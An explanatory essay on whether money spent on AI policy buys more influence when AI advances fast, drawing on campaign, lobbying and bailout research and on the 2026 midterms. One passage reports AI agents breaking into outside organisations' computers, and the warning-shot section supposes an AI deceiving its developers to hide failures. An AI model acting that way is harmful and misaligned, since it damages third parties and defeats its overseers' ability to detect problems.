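# Political and advocacy spending on AI policy when AI progress is fast

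## What political money buys and what fast AI progress changes

Companies, investors, charities and individual donors spend money to shape the rules governments write for AI. In the United States, this money pays for lobbyists, election advertising, public campaigns and the people who draft legislation. Two rival networks of political groups dominated this spending in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Leading the Future favours light federal rules and is funded by AI investors and executives. It spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First favours stricter rules and gets part of its money from the AI developer Anthropic and its staff. It spent more than $63 million.

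Political scientists have argued for decades about whether political money works. A narrower question is whether an extra dollar buys more or less influence over policy when AI is advancing quickly.

### The value of one more dollar

A donor needs two numbers to judge a political gift. One is how far an extra dollar moves the probability that a policy becomes law or, for a group defending the rules in force, the probability that a proposal fails. The other is how much that outcome is worth to the donor. The value of the dollar is their product:

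value of one more dollar = (Δp ÷ Δd) × V

Here Δp is the change in the policy's probability, Δd the change in spending, and V the value of the policy. The first factor depends on what both sides already spend, because the tenth million usually changes the probability less than the first. The formula does not include the probability that AI progress will be fast.

The value of a policy and the effect of a dollar on its odds of passage need not rise or fall together. Suppose a safety rule is worth three times as much if dangerous systems are one year away as it would be if they were fifteen years away, but the shorter deadline leaves Congress so little time that a dollar moves the odds of passage only a quarter as far. The dollar is then worth three quarters as much as it would be with the longer deadline. If it moves the odds half as far, it is worth one and a half times as much.

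Eric Neyman estimated both factors in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025). Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, had sponsored a state law that requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish their safeguards. Neyman put the chance that Bores would lose his primary by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6 percent, and the cost of one more vote at $300. By those estimates, $300,000 would buy 1,000 votes and raise his chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, at about $190,000 a point. Neyman counted money given on the campaign's first day as worth two and a half times as much as money given in the election year, because a strong start attracts endorsements, and made a 10 percent allowance for opponents who might respond by spending more. These adjustments brought the cost to about $85,000 a point.

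For the second factor, he guessed that wise rather than unwise decisions by the US government would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 5 percentage points, that Congress accounts for a tenth of those decisions, and that Bores would make Congress 2 percent better on AI. He multiplied these guesses and doubled the result to allow for higher offices Bores might hold later. This gives a reduction in risk of one in 5,000 if Bores won.

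These are one supporter's guesses, and the first factor is the more certain of the two. Dickens (2025), in *Epistemic Spot Check*, rebuilt the model with ranges in place of single figures and got a middle range of $36,000 to $380,000 a point. The range is wide mainly because the price of a vote is so uncertain. Dickens added that winning a seat is still some way from passing a law, and that the steps in between are much harder to model. About six months after the first essay, in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, Neyman estimated that $3,500 would bring in about five votes and add a little over 0.01 points to Bores's chances, whereas the October figure implied 0.04 points for the same sum. A point therefore cost about four times as much, even though he now thought a narrow result more likely, which makes each vote count for more.

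Fast AI progress reduces Neyman's second factor, because half of the value he assigned to a Bores win came from later offices, which take years to reach. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, 2026) argues more generally that backing candidates for state or junior national office is more valuable if full automation of AI research arrives in 2035 or 2045 than if it arrives by the end of 2027, because those offices lead to higher ones. Fast progress may therefore raise the stakes of the policy while removing half of the influence the donation was expected to have on it.

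The Forethought note, which its authors call rough, also concludes that someone able to work directly on preventing an AI takeover probably has the most effect on the shorter end of a two-to-ten-year horizon, and a funder on the longer end. On very short horizons, the supply of skilled people runs out before the money does, and tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well quickly. This argument is about philanthropy in general, and it applies only partly to elections because political advertising can absorb money faster than a research institute can.

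There is also an argument for the opposite view, that money matters more when AI moves fast. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, an essay on investing for charity, compares safety research to drawing ideas from an urn. Each draw counts for more when few years are left, because with many years left somebody else would probably have drawn the crucial idea anyway. But the essay adds that if progress is so fast that enough work can no longer be done in time, an extra draw may be worth less. It also concedes that the assumed link between AI progress and the value of money had no strong justification, and nobody seems to have measured that link since.

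### The routes from money to policy

Direct lobbying is the most straightforward way to influence policy. Paid representatives press officials on particular laws and regulations, and federal law requires them to report what they spend. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on lobbying in 2025, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report. Anthropic spent $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times what it spent in the same quarter a year earlier.

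Contributions go directly to a candidate's campaign. The law caps them at $3,500 per donor per election, so one person can give a candidate at most $7,000 across a primary and a general election. Large donors who want to spend more turn to independent spending through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't give to candidates or coordinate with them.

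Issue advocacy argues for a policy in public without asking for a vote for or against anyone. Much of it runs through non-profit groups, which take two main forms under the tax code. Charities under section 501(c)(3) offer donors a tax deduction but can do little lobbying and no election campaigning. Groups under section 501(c)(4) offer no deduction but may lobby as much as they like. *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* argues that AI safety donors have crowded into the first form, so a dollar given to the second does more. The argument comes from an advocate, but the tax deduction alone would push donors toward charities.

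The slowest route is to pay for knowledge through policy institutes, model bills ready for a sponsor to introduce, and fellowships that place specialists in government. Neyman's self-described wild guess was that a fellowship programme creates one additional career in AI governance for every $500,000 to $1 million spent. A television campaign can start within days, but it may take several years to develop a staff member who knows the subject and has a committee chair's trust, and emergency funding doesn't shorten that by much.

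### Donors, meetings and outcomes

Most research on money and politicians cannot easily tell whether donations buy meetings, because donors give to politicians who already agree with them, and politicians meet people they agree with. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaigning group, was asking members of the House of Representatives to cosponsor a bill to ban a chemical. It wrote to 191 House offices, all of one party, asking each to meet about a dozen of the group's local members.

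All of those members had given to political campaigns. The experimenters sorted the offices into groups of three similar legislators and randomly chose one office in each group to receive an email describing the visitors as local campaign donors. The other two offices received the same email with the words "local constituents" instead. Neither version said that the visitors had given to the legislator being contacted. The table shows how many offices offered a meeting at each level of seniority.

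| Most senior person offered | "Constituents" (127 offices) | "Donors" (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" barely changed whether the group got a meeting, but it did change whom they met. The group met someone at chief of staff level or above in eight offices when the email mentioned donors, against three when it didn't. These counts are small, though chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred. The gap for meetings with members of Congress is less certain (p = 0.07). Kalla and Broockman think real cheques would have a larger effect than two changed phrases in an email, which is plausible but untested.

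Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, got a different result in a different setting. They sent freedom-of-information requests to municipalities in five states and found no evidence that donors got better treatment. However, towns are legally required to answer records requests, while a chief of staff can choose whether to grant a half-hour meeting. Together, the two studies suggest that money buys access where officials have discretion over their time.

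Access does not guarantee influence. Only nine legislators cosponsored the chemical bill during the experiment, the same share in both groups, and the House never voted on it. Kalla and Broockman say their results leave open whether meetings affect policy. A meeting matters for what it may lead to, chiefly a chance to help draft a bill or amend it in committee.

*Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* (Baumgartner et al. 2008) examined a random sample of 98 issues on which groups lobbied the federal government between 1999 and 2002 and recorded which side got its way. Policy had not changed on 68 of them after two years, and on 58 after four. The side with the larger lobbying budget won 52 percent of the time, while the side with more high-ranking allies in government won 78 percent. Money did not decide most fights, but it helped. In the book's statistical model, a defender of existing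 policy with a strong resource advantage had a 94 percent chance of success, against 76 percent for one with a weak resource position.

Baumgartner's explanation is that existing policy already reflects the balance of power from earlier policy fights. Because that balance hardly shifts over a short period, extra lobbying should not predict policy change. This explanation fits AI less well, because some of the richest players in the field had barely any presence in Washington a few years ago, and few of the federal rules they are fighting over have been written.

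### From bill to law

A member of the House or Senate introduces a federal bill, which then goes to a committee. The committee may hold hearings, rewrite the text in a markup session, and vote on whether to send the bill further, but most bills never leave committee. Party leaders decide which of the remaining bills reach the floor. The House passes bills by simple majority, but the Senate needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate, so a minority can block a bill by filibuster. Both chambers must agree on the same text. The president can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber.

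The 2026 elections changed who controls these steps but removed none of them. Democrats take both chambers in January 2027 and will hold at least 54 Senate seats, according to Common Dreams' *After Blue Tsunami, It's Time for Democrats to Destroy the Senate Filibuster* (2026), which urges them to abolish the 60-vote rule. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) lists five approaches to reform under discussion and notes that President Trump's veto could make even the boldest of them useless until 2029. So for the next two years, an AI law needs Republican votes and Trump's signature.

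The length of this path affects the first factor in the formula. If the bill has an independent 50 percent chance at each of four stages (the committee, the House, the Senate and the president), its overall chance is 6.25 percent. A campaign that lifts the Senate's odds from 50 to 60 percent adds only 1.25 points. If some event had already raised the odds at each of the other three stages to 80 percent, the same campaign would add about 5 points. A group that wants to stop the bill needs to block it at only one stage.

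The federal budget is about $7 trillion a year, and Neyman argued that a single determined member of Congress can sometimes steer a small slice of it, which is still a great deal of money. In New York, a bill gets a vote only if the leaders of the two chambers schedule one, and Bores used up much of his standing with them to get his AI law passed.

### Primaries and general elections

Where one party always wins the general election, the primary in which it chooses its candidate in effect decides who gets the seat. New York's 12th district, where Bores ran, is one such district, and only about 90,000 people voted in its primaries in 2020, 2022 and 2024. Candidates in a primary share a party label, so an advertisement that makes one of them familiar can matter a good deal. By the general election most voters have a side, and the few who remain undecided are expensive to reach.

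The two AI networks spent $50.7 million in primaries, while 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an Intercept analysis of campaign filings. Leading the Future considered primaries the better place to build name recognition and shape candidates' views on AI, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. In The Intercept's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) wrote that a backlash from both parties had forced a change of tactics. Both explanations could be true, and the filings cannot show how much each one mattered.

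Election spending can also influence people outside the race. Molly White, a researcher and critic of the technology industry, told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law and that the spending was largely a message to other candidates. If she is right, the price per point of winning probability that Neyman and Dickens calculated leaves out part of what the money was for.

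### What counts as fast

Progress counts as fast here when AI changes faster than elections and legislation can respond. Bores announced his campaign on 20 October 2025. Had he won, he would have taken his seat on 3 January 2027, more than fourteen months after the first donations. In January 2026, Forethought included full automation of AI research by the end of 2027 among three scenarios worth planning for. In that scenario, which is far from certain, a new member would have less than a year to pass legislation before AI research was fully automated.

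Public opinion also shifted within a single campaign. Americans grew more worried about AI during 2026 amid a run of AI-enabled hacks and a backlash against data centres, NDTV Profit reported, and two thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Congress did not keep pace, and in July NPR reported that federal AI legislation was stalled, with lawmakers still working out how to take up the subject.

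People who accept all of this still disagree about what a donor should expect. Some think money buys more in a crisis, because a shock can open a policy window, a short period in which a stalled proposal can become law. Others think it buys less once the public is watching, because politicians then have more to fear from voters than from donors. A third group thinks the money that matters is spent beforehand, on the allies, experts and draft laws that there is no time to assemble once a crisis starts.

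## The case that money buys more influence in a crisis

The argument that money buys more influence in a crisis rests on how governments behave when something has gone badly wrong. Officials and legislators who could normally stop a proposal don't want voters to see them doing so. The government has to announce a response before it has time to design one, so it turns to a proposal that already exists. Few organisations have such a proposal and the standing to present it. The resulting law is as hard to repeal as any other, so whoever shaped it benefits for years. If all of this is right, a dollar spent during a crisis changes policy more than the same dollar in a quiet year, and the change lasts longer.

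For the four-stage bill described earlier, the same Senate campaign added about four times as much to the chance of passage once a shock had raised the odds at the other stages. A crisis can make money more valuable to opponents too. A campaign that cuts the Senate's odds from 50 to 40 percent lowers the bill's chance of passing by about 5 percentage points after such a shock, compared with 1.25 points in ordinary times.

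The best example for this position is from autumn 2008. On 29 September the House of Representatives voted down a bill that let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion rescuing the financial system. Stock prices plunged, and four days later the House passed it. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2009), in *The Political Economy of the U.S. Mortgage Default Crisis*, counted 59 members who changed their vote, 58 of them from no to yes. The bill still had to go through every legislative step, but fewer people were willing to use those steps to block it.

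The new law left a great deal undecided. The Treasury had planned to buy bad loans and mortgage securities from the banks, but eleven days after the law took effect it announced that it would buy shares in the banks instead. While officials were drafting the rescue, the heads of the eight largest financial institutions met regularly with Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and with Timothy Geithner of the New York Federal Reserve, according to *The politics of bailouts* (Vukovic, 2021). Officials in a hurry ask people they already know, who in 2008 included many bankers.

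Some kinds of rules made in haste last longer than others. The share-buying programme closed in December 2009, but the Federal Housing Finance Agency, a regulator created by a housing law in July 2008 during the same crisis, outlived the emergency. The inertia that Baumgartner found in ordinary policy fights makes new rules rare, but it also helps keep rules made during a crisis in place.

### Streams, windows and focusing events

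The idea of a policy window comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on US health and transport policy for his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon described three largely independent streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials see as needing action because a statistic such as unemployment has changed or an event has occurred. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists draft and revise, often for years before anyone in power takes an interest. The politics stream covers the public mood, elections and who holds office.

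A policy window opens when a problem has people's attention, a workable proposal exists and politicians have a motive to adopt it, but somebody still has to connect the three. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs, who put their own time, money and reputation into a proposal. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) reviews research, some of which divides them into visible entrepreneurs, such as lobbyists and advocates, and hidden ones, such as analysts and academics. Most windows close before anyone uses them, because attention moves to another subject faster than specialists can design a solution from scratch.

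Kingdon's account only partly supports the idea that donors should spend in a crisis. A donor can pay lobbyists to bring a proposal to the right officials while the policy window is open. But if the proposal has to exist already, the money to develop it must have been spent before the window opened.

Thomas Birkland, who studies the sudden events that open policy windows, counts an event as potentially focusing if it is rare and harmful, strikes a particular community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same moment. The last condition matters because defenders of existing policy usually prefer to keep a subject among specialists, which they can't do once an oil spill is on television. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) examines natural disasters and industrial accidents. Most of them changed which issues dominated debate in their field, and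 some drew interest groups into action. Groups then often fought over whether to widen the issue or contain it.

Birkland later became more cautious. In a 2019 conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, he called his earlier theory "rather mechanistic" and argued that an event doesn't guarantee policy change, though it can break a deadlock or speed up a trend already under way. Events also become symbols, which each group interprets to suit its existing goals.

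He described two ways of using the time after an event. Reformers try to attach a proposal to the problem before attention fades. Their opponents try to slow the process until the alarm has passed and people notice what the proposal would cost. Money can help either side, but delay may be cheaper to buy because it doesn't require a finished bill.

### Who got the emergency money

Most of the statistical evidence for this position comes from bailouts. The Treasury's share-buying programme, the largest part of the 2008 rescue fund known as TARP, invested $204.9 billion in 707 financial institutions. Regulators did not publish the names of applicants, so Duchin and Sosyura (2011), in *The Politics of Government Investment*, compiled a list from company filings and press releases. They determined whether 537 firms, about nine in ten of the eligible public firms, had applied, and found that 80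 percent had. Political ties made no reliable difference to which firms applied, but they did affect which ones the government approved. The effect on approval remained after they accounted for firms' size, financial health and the other criteria that regulators had announced.

| Political tie | Increase in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| A director who had worked at the Treasury or a banking regulator | 9.1 points |
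| Lobbying one standard deviation higher, adjusted for firm size | 7.6 points |
| Headquarters in the district of a member of a key House finance committee | 6.3 points |
| Campaign contributions one standard deviation higher, adjusted for firm size | 5.0 points |

Large banks lobby more, and their failure would do more damage, so an impartial government might produce a similar pattern. Duchin and Sosyura therefore left out the largest banks and compared firms of similar size. They also checked ties that should not have helped, such as lobbying agencies with no role in the rescue, donations to candidates who lost, and directors whose connection had lapsed before 2008. These had little effect. After the bailout, the firms with the strongest ties had quarterly stock returns, relative to the market, about 1.4 percentage points lower than the firms with the weakest ties. If connections had only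 helped officials to identify sound banks, the connected firms should have done better.

In *Corporate lobbying, political connections, and the bailout of banks*, Blau, Brough and Thomas (2013) also reported that politically active firms were more likely to receive TARP money. In *Central Bank Intervention and the Role of Political Connections*, Blau found a similar pattern in the Federal Reserve's emergency lending during the same crisis.

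Vukovic objected that none of the earlier TARP studies had established causation. Banks that took more risks had more reason to lobby and more need of a rescue, and the control variables might not capture all of that. To address this, Vukovic used the November 2008 election, which fell in the middle of the bailout, to compare firms connected to politicians who had barely won with firms connected to politicians who had barely lost. These races were decided by less than one percentage point, so luck probably settled the result. A narrow win raised the connected firm's bailout by about 13 percent on average.

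This is the strongest evidence that political ties enlarged bailouts, but the effect is modest and applies only to firms that received some money. A tie could be a donation, a lobbying contact or an executive who had once worked in government, so the 13 percent doesn't measure the return on any one kind of spending. The timing also fits poorly with the claim that money buys more influence in a crisis, because financial lobbying had been rising for several years before the crash, and candidates raised much of their money for the 2008 campaign before the bailout existed.

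The pandemic relief of 2020 is a messier case. The Paycheck Protection Program gave small businesses loans that they did not have to repay if they spent most of the money on wages. In *The Politics of the Paycheck Protection Program*, Igan, Lambert and Mishra (2021) matched loans above $150,000 to lobbying records going back to 2016 and found that firms that lobbied got loans about 60 percent larger than those of other firms.

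However, the firms that lobbied were five to ten times as large, and the programme based the size of a loan on the borrower's payroll, so a bigger firm would have got a bigger loan even without lobbying. Igan and colleagues adjusted for firm characteristics and compared firms within the same industry and city, but they still warned readers not to treat the 60 percent as an effect of lobbying, because firms with lobbyists might be better at dealing with government programmes. The association was also weaker in closely contested districts.

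Ordinary banking relationships may have mattered more than lobbying in the first weeks, when the initial fund ran out in two weeks. Qu (2025) used records covering more than 26 million US firms and found that, in April 2020, firms that had previously used a government-backed loan scheme were about 29 percentage points more likely to receive relief than otherwise similar firms, an advantage they had gained through borrowing rather than lobbying.

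Governments can also restrict lobbying in a crisis. In January 2009, three months into the bank programme, the Treasury formally restricted contacts with lobbyists about applications. Duchin and Sosyura's results cover the whole period, so they can't show how well the restriction worked.

### Sharing out money and choosing the rule

A bank that applied for bailout money wanted a share of a fund that Congress had already created, and few people had a strong interest in stopping any particular bank from getting one. Donors on AI policy mostly want to decide what the law will require, and they face organised opponents. The bailout studies are therefore weaker evidence about spending on AI policy than the size of their numbers suggests.

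Mian and colleagues addressed the question more directly by studying the House vote that created the rescue fund. Members who had received one standard deviation more in contributions from the financial industry were about 6 percentage points more likely to vote for it on 3 October. This could be entirely because donors prefer politicians who share their views. But among the 24 members who were not running for re-election, past contributions made almost no difference to how they voted. That fits the idea that members vote with their next campaign in mind, though 24 is a small sample.

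Those results do not show that late money is worth more. Mian and colleagues measured each member's average contributions per election cycle, and got nearly the same result using contributions from 2008 alone. The relationship was strongest among members who had received little and flattened out among those who had received a lot, which suggests that an additional dollar had the least effect on members who had already received a lot. Money also does not seem to explain the crucial vote switches between the two votes. Members were more likely to switch if their districts had more mortgage defaults or more workers in finance, and less likely if they were conservative.

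During the pandemic, one company paid a lobbyist to seek a change in a relief bill and got the change within weeks. The bill's first draft limited loans to firms with up to 500 employees. ProPublica's *How hotel chains got a slice of government aid for small businesses* describes how EOS Investors, a New York hotel investment company above that limit, hired a Washington lobbyist for the first time in March 2020. EOS wanted the limit to apply to each hotel instead of the whole company, and the final law applied it that way for hotel and restaurant chains. On the loan programme's second day, EOS's bank approved it for loans worth between $6.1 million and $13.35 million.

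Dividing EOS's loans by the $10,000 it paid its lobbying firm gives a return of $610 to $1,335 per dollar, which almost certainly far overstates what the lobbying achieved. By the time EOS's lobbyist joined the effort, trade associations for hotels, restaurants, franchises and broadcasters were already asking for the same exception. Trade groups and restaurant companies spent millions on lobbying that quarter, including on these provisions, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Who Does the Paycheck Protection Program Work For?*. EOS might well have received its loans even if it had spent nothing, because the exception applied to every chain.

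The choice of lobbyist also matters. Between 1999 and 2006, Michael Bopp had worked for Senator Susan Collins, who co-wrote the original proposal, and for the Senate committee she chaired. EOS hired someone who had spent years building a relationship with a senator, rather than trying to build one in a month. Emergency money can buy influence when such a person is available and the request is simple to explain. A hotel chain asking for a different way of counting employees met both conditions. A group asking Congress to regulate a technology that most members have never worked on may find nobody suitable to hire.

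### After the AI incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, a series of incidents became public in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into the computers of outside organisations. Members of Congress quickly produced proposals. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban AI superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), one of the bill's criteria for superintelligence is the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation, as the agents had just done.

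Other proposals were older, including the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, before the incidents became public. It already required developers to report AI incidents and submit to independent audits, and it let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. By 18 November it had 11 cosponsors from both parties. Its co-author, Representative Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to widen incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, according to Politico reporting summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Kingdon would have predicted this order of events, in which specialists already had a solution in circulation when the problem arrived, and legislators then adjusted the solution to fit.

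It is much harder to establish who supplied the bills' text. Crowell & Moring name each bill's sponsors but do not trace the drafts to outside groups. Federal lobbying reports list the bills a client discussed but give only one dollar total for the quarter, so they are little help. These sources do not connect any payment by the industry network or the safety network to a particular proposal made after the incidents.

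The dates provide a little evidence. In November, Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, published a roadmap that called for mandatory incident reporting, government power to stop the release of catastrophically risky models, and liability rules. The FRONTIER Act had included incident reporting and a power to suspend models since June, so the roadmap cannot have been the source of those ideas, though it may have made them more respectable among Republicans and company executives.

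By 1 December none of these bills had become law, and the fastest federal response was a voluntary agreement between the White House and AI companies. So far the incidents have produced attention and proposals, but they have not persuaded the people who can block a law to step aside. The claim that a crisis can do that is the part of the argument the 2008 bailout supports best. The difference may be due to who was hurt. The stock market fell within hours of the House vote in 2008, and voters could see the loss in their own savings, while the AI break-ins harmed a small number of organisations. Supporters of the crisis position can fairly reply that it is too early to judge, since Birkland looks for the effects of an event over the following two years and the new Congress does not meet until January.

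Congress moved faster after a different shock. On 29 October the *New York Times* first reported on a scandal involving Nvidia and a major customer accused of helping restricted chips reach China. Within weeks, lawmakers were circulating revised versions of four existing chip bills to attach to the annual defence bill, as Lau and colleagues report, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding restrictions. Lawmakers already had proposals to work from and a large bill, passed every year, to attach them to.

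Nvidia's experience doesn't suggest that its influence was greatest during the crisis. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. In November 2026, while Congress discussed tightening the rules, Nvidia was looking for Democratic lobbyists and lawyers to help limit its losses. By 1 December there was no sign of how well this would work.

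More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which will act as a rapid-response body when an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it. The caucus will draw on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services to work out what happened. This may help Congress react sensibly, but it will also give an advantage to whoever those members already know.

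### Relying on a warning shot

AI safety writers use the term "warning shot" for an AI failure serious enough to frighten governments but small enough to recover from. Some argue that binding rules are unlikely without one, because legislatures seldom act against harms that haven't happened yet, so advocates should expect a warning shot and be ready to use it. Others argue that nobody can count on one. The first serious failure might be too large to recover from, and a system capable of deceiving its developers might avoid the small failures that would reveal the deception. Even a clear warning could lead to the wrong response, or to a burst of concern that fades before any legislation passes.

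Congress's reaction to the break-ins in the summer of 2026 gives some support to the worry that a crisis could produce the wrong response. Members have treated the same break-ins as several different problems. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to let people sue the developers and operators of agents that hack. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants federal standards for how organisations use agents securely. Representative Ted Lieu wants developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, while Sanders and Casar want to pause advanced development. Congress could pass a law that requires better security at companies that use agents but does not affect the development of more capable ones, which would disappoint many people who had hoped for a warning shot.

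A donor has to decide whether to hold money back for such an event. Suppose a dollar spent in a window moves the odds of passage four times as far as a dollar spent now, as in the four-stage example, and that held money is worth nothing if no window opens, because AI will have advanced too far for it to help. Holding the dollar then makes sense only if the chance of a usable window is above 25 percent. If the rush means each dollar moves the odds only twice as far, the chance must be above 50 percent.

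Fast AI progress probably makes incidents more frequent, which favours waiting, but it also shortens the time in which leftover money could still do some good, which favours spending now. The multiplier of four is only an illustration. It assumes that a donor can hire the necessary people during the crisis as easily as before it, as EOS did when it wanted one clause changed in a relief bill.

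## The case that money buys less when the public is watching

A crisis that opens a policy window also draws public attention to the issue. People who favour spending in a crisis count that attention as an advantage, but it can hurt a company whose aims are unpopular. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper made the best-known version of this argument in his 2011 book *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, writing that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Salience is how much attention the public and the media give an issue, as distinct from what they think about it. For example, most voters would probably say that AI companies should face safety audits, but few follow the bills that would require them.

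If Culpepper is right, each dollar the AI industry spends on politics buys the most influence when the public isn't paying attention. Fast AI progress brings incidents and headlines, so it should reduce how much influence each dollar buys.

### Quiet and noisy politics

Politics is quiet, in Culpepper's sense, when companies and officials settle the rules on a subject that voters ignore. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) explains why this suits both sides. Officials need the companies' technical knowledge and want companies to do well, and legislators gain little from studying something their voters don't care about.

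Politics becomes noisy when voters start to care about an issue. Legislators then worry that seeming to favour business could lose them an election. Rival groups find it easier to recruit, and reporters look harder at what companies claim. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, puts most weight on the reporters, who want the scoop even when a large corporation owns their newspaper.

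A rough calculation shows how public attention changes the price of a legislator's support. Suppose 300,000 people vote in her district, 70 percent of them oppose something a donor wants, and one in twenty of the opponents who hear that she backed it will abandon her because of it. She loses 210 votes if 2 percent of the opponents hear about it and 4,200 if 40 percent do.

At $300 a vote, the price Neyman assumed for a New York primary, the donor would need to spend $63,000 to make up the first loss and $1.26 million to make up the second. The advertisements work as well as before, but each dollar makes up a twentieth as large a share of the loss. The other numbers are invented, and a vote in a general election would cost more than $300.

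Voters can follow only a few issues at a time, so Culpepper expects them to discipline governments on those and leave the rest of economic policy to quiet politics. He adds that voters influence governments only when governments think voters are paying attention. A politician who wrongly believes that voters are watching will therefore behave much as if they were.

### Evidence from Washington and Brussels

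Most studies of money in politics cover one issue or a handful, so the random sample of 98 federal issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed is a useful check. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) drew on more than 300 interviews from that project and on records of more than 1,200 organisations. Businesses and professional associations had far more money than citizen groups, but organisations with more money were no more likely to be on the winning side.

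One reason is that the money was fairly evenly split on most issues. Citizen groups often worked alongside companies, and when one side spent heavily, others often mobilised against it. An example is the banks' long campaign to have Congress limit whom credit unions could sign up. Credit unions are non-profit lenders that serve a defined group of members, such as the staff of a hospital.

The banks had a large campaign fund and contacts in every congressional district, while the credit unions had a small-town image and a sympathetic regulator. A banking lobbyist told the researchers that his side realised it could not win over the public and turned to newspaper editorial boards. He said this failed too, because "no one wants to tax mom and pop".

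The credit union story fits Culpepper's claim, but the sample as a whole fits it less neatly. Most issues in a random selection of federal issues are ones few voters follow, where his claim implies money should have the most influence. The two may be consistent because Culpepper was writing about business as a whole, while companies lobby against each other on many of these issues. Spending on AI policy is partly like this, since AI money funds both of the rival networks.

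Stevens and De Bruycker (2020) tested the effect of attention more directly in *Influence, affluence and media salience*. They surveyed 183 lobbyists who had worked on 41 EU policy issues. Greater economic resources were associated with more influence on issues that received little media coverage, but the association was much weaker on issues that received a lot. This fits Culpepper's prediction, though surveys of lobbyists are imperfect evidence of who changed a law. The study also covers only lobbying budgets, because the EU has nothing like the American super PAC.

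In *Interest Group Success in the European Union* (2015), Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall examined 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010 and found that business groups were, on average, less successful than citizen groups. Companies were often resisting new regulation that the Commission and the European Parliament both wanted. These results may understate the power of business, because the 70 exclude any proposal that companies had already persuaded the Commission to drop.

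### How companies fight in public

Morgan and Ibsen object that an issue's salience is not fixed. Companies, campaigners and politicians all try to raise or lower it, and business sometimes gains by raising it. German banks did this over EU rules on how much capital a bank must hold. The subject is technical and could easily have stayed out of public view, but the banks told small companies and trade unions that the rules would make it harder to borrow. The EU loosened the requirements afterwards.

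Swiss business associations did something similar when a referendum proposed a higher inheritance tax to pay for earlier retirement. They warned that investors would leave and that the tax would ruin family firms. Voters rejected the proposal by a wide margin.

Prominent business campaigns can also fail. In 2013, 67.9 percent of Swiss voters approved limits on executive pay despite opposition from business. British companies that warned about the cost of leaving the European Union in 2016 also lost, after their opponents labelled the warnings "Project Fear". Companies seem to have done better when they agreed with each other and when voters believed ordinary people would bear the cost.

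The data-centre industry had trouble meeting the second condition in 2026. Its case rested on jobs, investment and tax revenue. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) cites a study by the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation that put past and planned investment in the state's data centres at $40 billion through 2030. But many residents already blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, so the industry's opponents were the ones who could argue that ordinary people would pay.

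AI companies are also divided. Culpepper describes how British banks shared an interest in resisting reform after the financial crisis, until it became clear that the government would impose new rules. Each bank then focused on how the rules would affect it. An AI developer that expects some federal law to pass has a similar reason to stop fighting the law and argue over which companies it covers.

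Culpepper also acknowledges that attention helps groups with less money only if people get broadly the same news, and that populist politics has made many people distrust the mainstream press. A company accused of writing its own rules can tell a sympathetic audience that the accusation is false, and much of that audience may never see the evidence.

### Money on the popular side

Public attention weakens a donor whose aims the public dislikes, but it can help a donor whose aims are popular. In the district example, if 70 percent of voters favoured the donor's policy, the representative would gain more from supporting it as more people heard about it, and the donor would have less persuading to do.

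The safety network is mostly in this position. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults, 91 percent considered AI guardrails important and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Questions like these overstate support for regulation because they name a benefit and ask people to give up something abstract, but different wording is unlikely to reduce 86 percent to a minority.

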